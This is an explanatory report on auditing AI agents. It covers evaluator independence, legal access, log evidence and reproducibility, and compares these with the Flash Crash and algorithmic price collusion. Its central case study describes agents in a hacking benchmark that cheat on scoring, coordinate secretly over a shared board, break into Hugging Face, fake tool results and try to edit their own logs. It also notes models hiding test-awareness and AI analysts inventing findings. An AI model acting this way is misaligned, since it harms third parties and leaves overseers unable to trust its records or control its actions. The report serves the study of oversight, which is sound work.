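Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have editorial independence. But as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

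Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators who have already worked with it control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

The companies have good reasons to want some control. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could carry valuable methods to a competitor, deliberately or not. The negotiators have therefore discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. A detailed report on a flaw in a company's safeguards could also help an attacker. Testing outside the company carries risks too. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond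 the intended boundaries of a test at two outside testing partners.

Some facts may be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. The rewards used in training, for instance, could interest a competitor, but they are also direct evidence of whether training encouraged deception. If OpenAI redacts them, Apollo can publish its conclusion but readers can't check it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has downsides. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

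Even auditors with deep access can work under restrictive terms, as METR and Redwood Research did in a review they published on 22 October. Each organisation sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but were escorted and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in the system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

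The November agreements are better in this respect. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". The rules for what employees say are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

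OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and Mowshowitz warns that this could discourage other employees from speaking at all. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, regards the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

One compromise is to show a smaller group the material withheld from the public. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive full reports and can speak to the assessors directly. This should make it harder for managers to hide a bad result from the board. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls the company, so it can't reassure people who distrust that organisation. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues envisage an oversight body that would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Such a body could confirm that OpenAI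 had removed a trade secret rather than an embarrassing finding, without making the removed material public.

### Access that a company cannot refuse

All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent. OpenAI says its programme is partly a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September. The accord doesn't specify how reviews should work. Government testers have also depended on consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British testing bodies as voluntary.

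The European Union's AI Act gives officials stronger powers. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if it lacks the information to judge whether the provider complies, or if it needs to investigate EU-wide risks. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Experts appointed by the Commission would therefore not need the provider's goodwill to be invited back.

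California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but the Act doesn't require them to let any in. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this requirement. An outsider can compare such a document with the company's public conduct, but not with its internal records.

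Investigators can obtain those records in other ways. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies. It can generally order a company to produce documents and have its staff testify, and can ask a court to enforce the order. California sued OpenAI in November, and a lawsuit normally lets each side demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". California would have to prove this in court.

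Legal compulsion deals with silent withdrawal and selective refusal better than a contract can, but it doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. The FTC usually has to keep what it collects confidential, the AI Act protects trade secrets and source code, and a court may seal sensitive exhibits. Investigators also have to stay within the legal question before them, and a lawsuit usually concerns harm that has already happened. An embedded evaluator could notice a fault during training, when the company can fix it easily.

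A transport inspector with a legal right to see the delivery firm's driving records could show that the firm had broken the legal limit on drivers' hours, even if it refused to cooperate. She would have no particular reason to ask whether villages wait longer for their medicines. The pharmacies' auditor would ask about this, but the firm can end the auditor's visit at any time.

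## What logs can and cannot establish

Even a transport inspector with every legal power can read only the records that exist. If the delivery firm's software stored each payment but not the earlier offers, she could learn that a driver earned £78 for route 14, but not whether the agent had first offered someone else £60. Her findings depend on decisions the firm's engineers made, perhaps years earlier, about which events to record and how long to keep the records.

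### What an agent's log should hold

A log is a stored record of events in a system, and a transcript is the log of one agent's run. Suppose a box of insulin reached a village five hours after collection, and the pharmacies' auditor wants to know why. She would need entries from the agent's log.

| Entry | Example | What she couldn't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights and settings in use that morning | Whether last week's update caused the fault |
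| Inputs | Standing instructions, the order list, drivers' messages | Whether anyone told the agent that the box held medicine |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote before it chose a driver | Whether the model wrote anything about the four-hour rule |
| Tool calls | Each request to the map service, each offer to a driver | What the agent did |
| Results | A reply that the trip would take 40 minutes | Whether the agent acted on wrong information |
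| Permissions | The accounts and tools open to the agent, and who approved exceptions | Whether the agent went beyond what the firm allowed |
| Times | The time of each event, from a shared clock | Whether news of a delay arrived before or after the agent chose the driver |

The log's results column records the reply that reached the agent. If something altered that reply after the map service sent it, only the map service's own log would hold the original.

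### Five tests of a log as evidence

Before she relies on a log, the auditor should test five properties:

- Completeness: whether the log contains every event that matters.
- Integrity: whether the entries were true when the software wrote them, and whether anyone has changed them since.
- Timing: whether the recorded times put events in the right order.
- Reproducibility: whether someone who restores the recorded conditions gets the same behaviour.
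- Readability: whether people can understand the entries well enough, and soon enough, to use them.

An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete, because a missing entry leaves no trace there. She needs a second source. For example, she could pick 100 payments at random from the firm's bank statements and look for each one in the log. If she finds them all, then by the rule of three the log is probably missing at most 3% of payments. The check would not cover offers that drivers refused, because those produced no payments.

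Engineers can make later changes to a log easy to detect. A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a piece of text, and changing even one letter of the text gives a different code. If every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who alters Monday's entry must also alter all the later ones to hide the change. If the firm sends the newest hash to the auditor every evening, the auditor can detect those alterations. But hashes can't show whether an entry was correct in the first place. If a broken thermometer reads 4 degrees in a hot van, the log will keep the wrong temperature.

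Small timing errors can also reverse the apparent order of events. If two computers' clocks differ by three seconds, the agent may appear in the log to have raised its price in response to a rival when the rival was responding to the agent.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If the auditor checks a log by giving the same model the same input again, she may get a different reply, even with identical weights.

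Sampling is one reason two runs on the same input can differ. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, or fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives one driver's name a probability of 60% and another's 40%, two runs may well choose different drivers. Engineers can remove this source of variation by logging the random numbers and reusing them, or by making the software always take the most likely token.

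The arithmetic can still vary. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

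On a shared server, the order in which the chip adds numbers can depend on other people's requests. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch may affect how the chip divides up each sum. The reply a user gets can then depend on how busy the server was, which the user's own log probably doesn't record.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order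 of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds and the standard version took 26.

An agent is even harder to rerun, because the world has changed since the first run. For example, the driver who accepted route 14 in March may have left the city. The auditor can avoid this problem by giving the model the results recorded during the first run instead of making new requests.

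She may not need an exact repetition. She could restart the model 100 times from the moment just before it chose the driver. If it made the same choice in 90 runs, the choice was typical of the model, and if it did so in only one, it was probably a rare accident. She would need access to the model to do this, because even a perfect log of one run can't show how often the model would have acted differently.

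### What reasoning text may leave out

A model's chain of thought is the easiest part of a transcript to misread, because it looks like an explanation. It may contain useful reasoning and still omit something that influenced the result.

Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on questions with a scoring flaw that allowed cheating. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of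 the time.

A simple hint can change a model's answer without the model writing out any steps. METR ran similar tests in 2025 with hints too complicated for the models to use without working through them, and found the written reasoning much more informative. An auditor can therefore expect to learn more from the reasoning behind a long, difficult plan than from that behind a quick choice between two drivers.

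The evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was sometimes aware that it was being tested but didn't mention it. However, OpenAI reports that models it investigated that summer wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive automated graders.

A mention of a hint in a model's log is much better evidence that the hint influenced the answer than the lack of a mention is evidence that it didn't. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced an answer. If influential hints appear in the log 25% of the time and other hints never do, finding no mention lowers that chance only to about 43%.

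### The attack on Hugging Face

The models that OpenAI investigated attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' logs. The attack began with tests on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that would prove its success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents.

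Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages on an internal service they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They also developed conventions for pausing or vetoing each other's actions.

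Much of this work went into cheating. The agents had found a way to calculate the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag that an agent hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had set up no such check. On 11 July hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran commands on its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

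### The terms of the outside inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the exercises had contributed to the behaviour.

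The agreement left out several questions that matter at least as much for preventing another attack. The researchers did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and staff performed. They also did not cover the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

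OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased the rest. They state that, apart from redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no fee, but the researchers used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that OpenAI dictated the terms. The terms date from July, months before the company's November agreements with four assessors.

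### How the records held up

The first transcripts were badly incomplete. OpenAI initially supplied about 80 and then some 200 more, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers also received a copy of the message board, so they picked messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity, so even an accurate report based on them could have missed most of the attack.

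For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues then tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93, a likely writer for six more, and no writer for one. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one failure in 100, as much as 4.7% of the messages could have come from agents outside the set. The check also couldn't detect agents that joined the attack without posting.

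Most transcripts were also missing small fragments. The software around the agents sometimes reset, which erased recent events, and some transcripts ended too early. Allowing for these gaps, the researchers estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Integrity was a more unusual problem, because the agents had tried to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that an agent had deliberately faked. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. However, their search missed some fakes they knew about, so the true share is probably higher, and they can't rule out subtler ones. They also found many attempts to edit or delete past entries, but none that succeeded.

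OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible, because a log can accurately record what a tool returned to an agent even if the returned text was false. OpenAI may also have meant different logs. Neither report resolves this. An auditor would have stronger evidence with a second record that the agents couldn't reach, such as a separate computer's record of the commands that actually ran.

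The copy of the message board is open to a similar doubt, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, since the attempts they saw had failed, but they had no transcripts from the last few days before OpenAI made the copy.

The transcripts gave only rough times for the start and end of each run. The researchers estimated the times of individual actions from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 12:00 and then 12:20 after 40 steps, they would estimate that the tenth step happened at 12:05. To test this method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from those around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within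 five minutes.

This test favoured stretches of a transcript with many known times, and its worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Most of the errors are too small to change the overall history of the attack, but they can change which agent appears to have done something first. For example, at least three agents seem to have faked a tool result before the agent whose method spread to the others, but the researchers acknowledge that this apparent order could be due to inaccurate times.

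The researchers couldn't test reproducibility. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The researchers therefore couldn't restart an agent from the moment it found the board, remove the other agents' messages and count how often it still joined the attack.

Without such experiments, the causes of the behaviour are hard to separate. An AI classifier looked for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, in task solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. Most agents expressed more than one motive, so the transcripts can't show which agents would have joined without a particular one. Before the inquiry, METR had asked that outside investigators be able to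 run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI has since run one experiment of this kind. The company found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI alone.

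Reading the transcripts was also very difficult because many were millions of tokens long. A transcript of three million tokens contains roughly 2.25 million words, which would take a person about 150 hours to read. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than a hundred working years.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, only part of which the researchers could check. One analyst left much of the data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told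 The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack it was investigating, which makes its analysis harder to trust. The researchers noticed no lies in the analysis but aren't confident they would have caught one.

People also misread the records. On their first two visits, the researchers thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of some joint project. On the third, with fuller transcripts, they learned it was usually an agent's name.

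Some findings are much firmer because they come from explicit statements in the transcripts. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers also report that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and that none did. That count is less certain because it depends on an AI reader having found every case.

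### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

If a van's thermometer records 9 degrees at 10:02 and nobody checks the log until Friday, the reading is found too late to protect the insulin on board. OpenAI had a similar problem. Its technical report, published the same day as the outside inquiry's report, covers a longer period and includes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
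|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report gives no response |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
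| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Stopped the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not grasped the board's significance by early July. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Metz and Stone's news report, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, centres on this admission. Jackson and Ford (2026) also count several missed chances in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

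OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had discussed cheating openly for days. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Also, when an alert reached people in June, they let the test continue.

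A rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter as much as a better monitor. Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Outsiders still can't judge why staff chose differently in June. The outside inquiry excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, and OpenAI is reviewing its own processes separately.

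The two reports also interpret some of the evidence differently. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, though they acknowledge the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The reports even differ on how many Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14. They may have counted different things, but a reader can't tell from the reports.

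The records of one incident also can't show whether it is part of a pattern. METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to lead or review the most serious investigations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be certain, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, however, requires large developers to report some safety incidents to the state.

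### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 applies the same minimum to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must also monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This duty to act addresses the failure of June 2026 more directly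 than any storage rule.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

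Article 12 is quite general about what a log must contain. It doesn't mention reasoning text, tool results or permissions, and it doesn't require hashes or a copy outside the provider's control. It is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance. Their logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

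Even if these articles had already applied, they would probably not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Hacking exercises aren't among the high-risk uses, and the Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market.

The delivery firm might have to comply, because the Act's list includes systems that allocate work according to people's individual behaviour. If the routing agent favoured drivers who had rarely refused an offer, the firm would probably have to keep its logs for at least six months. If a driver began to suspect after eight months that the agent had been passing her over, the firm might already have lawfully deleted the evidence. Even if the firm still had its logs, they would cover only its own offers, whereas securities regulators can compare records from many traders.

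## How the limits differ in markets and public institutions

Securities regulators can compare records from many traders, but they first have to collect and match them. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation. They had no single log of the market and could not rerun the day's trading. Amsterdam's city government, by contrast, owned the model it built to screen welfare applications and could test it repeatedly, but the model still produced results the city had not expected in its live trial.

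### The Flash Crash

The crash began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders use it to bet on the whole share market or to insure against a fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees contracts such as the E-mini. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official account at length in *The Flash Crash* (2010), and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds some details from that account.

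| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owns |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets buy it and sell shares, which spreads the fall |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
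| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

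The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. Volume stopped being a good proxy for how much the market could absorb when traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, such a program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, though no new buyer has arrived.

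Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that Thursday and the three days before it, with the account numbers of buyers and sellers. They classed 16 of Thursday's 15,422 accounts as high-frequency traders. As a group, these accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. They traded much the same way while prices were falling as they had earlier in the week. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at a good price before slower traders could reach them. Because their trading changed so little, an auditor who had studied one of their programs on Monday might have seen nothing unusual.

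The study refines the official account more than it challenges it. The two aren't independent, since the regulators drew partly on an early version of the study. Outsiders can't easily check either one because the data are confidential, and the CFTC cut off academic access after the first results appeared.

A more serious challenge came in April 2015, when American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, his orders just before the crash were bets worth about $200 million that prices would fall, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers.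 Sarao later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, but his plea doesn't establish how much of the crash he caused. The mutual fund's sale was about 20 times as large as his orders, although a spoofer's orders can move prices without being filled.

Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected the spoofing in their data, which covered only completed trades. Even with a record of every order, investigators would struggle to divide the blame. The fund's program, the spoofing and the high-frequency trading could all have contributed, and nobody can repeat the afternoon with one of them removed.

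The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. For the preliminary findings alone, the SEC analysed data on over 19 billion traded shares, and the best offers for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond, Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports. The SEC explains that regulators studying several markets at once had to collect and merge data from many organisations. The records came in different formats and sometimes lacked a common identifier, so staff could not always tell which entries belonged to the same order.

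### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body, FINRA, to build one shared record, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes its history and costs. The system collects a report each time someone places, passes on, changes, cancels or completes an order for shares or for options listed on an exchange. Suppose a broker sends an order for 1,000 shares to one exchange, which fills 400, and then tries a second exchange before cancelling the rest. Each firm gives the order its own number, and the system uses these numbers to link the reports into a single history. The older system for requesting records from brokers covers only completed trades, so it is of little use for detecting spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel.

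The builders declared the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The estimate in the 2016 plan was about 58 billion records per trading day, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or roughly 610 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget was still about $156 million after some cost cuts.

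The original plan would also have given regulators every customer's identity. Critics objected to a government database of what each American buys and sells, and the SEC removed personal data in stages. In 2020 it let the operators leave out Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it did the same for Americans' names and addresses, and in January 2026 it allowed the operators to delete the personal data they already held. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask the brokers for the customer's name.

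Several lawsuits threaten what remains of the consolidated audit trail (CAT). A federal appeals court struck down the system's funding arrangement in 2025, and industry groups challenged its replacement in March 2026. Another case disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all. The SEC has also cut how long the operators must keep data and how much processing they must do, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the whole system, and Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* notes that one question is whether to eliminate it. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the SEC should run the system itself and pay for it from its own budget.

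The trail also leaves out futures, including the E-mini contract where the 2010 crash began. It covers shares and listed options, so if that crash happened again, the SEC could trace the fall from share to share much faster than before. But investigators would still have to match those records with futures data from elsewhere.

### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause on 6 May was a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. The exchange didn't need to know about the mutual fund or Sarao to apply it. The designers of a circuit breaker, like those of the delivery firm's £80 filter, specify an outcome to prevent without specifying its possible causes. The pause gave buyers time to notice how cheap the contracts had become. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses, each followed by an auction that gathers orders before trading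 restarts, so that being fastest brings no advantage.

Since 2013 American exchanges have halted all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Falling prices triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020, during the panic over Covid-19, though nobody had a pandemic in mind when writing the rule.

A halt limits how fast prices fall but not how far. If investors have good reason to think companies are worth 30% less, they will go on selling when trading resumes. A halt also protects only the market it covers. On 6 May many shares kept falling after the E-mini had recovered. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* reports that the automated systems of firms that normally stand ready to buy had paused when prices moved suddenly.

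Traders may also change their behaviour because they know the rule, as the Lucas critique implies. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, so the rule may have sped up the falls it was meant to interrupt. Engineers could have proved that the exchange's software would stop trading at 7%, but not that the rule would make moves of that size rarer.

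### Prices that programs learn to keep high

A market crash is easy to notice, but if sellers' programs gradually settle on prices that are too high, customers may never find out, because they can't see what prices would have been in a more competitive market.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed how this could happen in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their basic simulation, two firms repeatedly sell similar products, and a separate learning program sets each firm's price. Each round, a program chooses one of 15 prices. Its only information is the two prices from the previous round and its own profits. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so the program keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates of the long-run profit from choosing each price after each pair. At first it often tries prices at random, but it adjusts its estimates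 after every round and relies on them more and more.

The programs have no way to communicate except through prices, and nobody instructs them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result by

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0% means that the firms compete fully, and a gain of 100% means that they earn as much as a single monopoly would. With two firms, the average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. In the main setting, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

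High prices could simply have meant that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels deter members from cutting prices.

Language models can reach a similar result much sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. They told some agents not to undermine profitability and reminded others that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents given the reminder charged less, but both groups charged more than the competitive price, and neither set of instructions mentioned cooperating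 with the rival.

Critics doubt that such experiments resemble real markets. The programs in the 2020 study typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years at one price a day. Real firms also face new competitors, changing costs and customers whose demand follows no fixed formula. Hadfield and Koh attribute another objection to work by Abada and Lambin, which is that the programs may collude because they stop experimenting too early. When researchers forced them to explore more, prices moved towards the competitive level. On this view, high prices come from a learning defect that better programs might not have. Hadfield and Koh also describe later work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which simulated traders with a similar defect all learned to trade timidly, even though random noise obscured what the others did.

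The language-model experiment addresses the objection about speed but not the one about realism, since its customers were also simulated. Some evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely around 2017. Assad and colleagues found that in places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only where all of them seemed to have adopted it. They had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how the stations set prices. Their findings make the danger credible outside simulations but don't show what the programs had learned.

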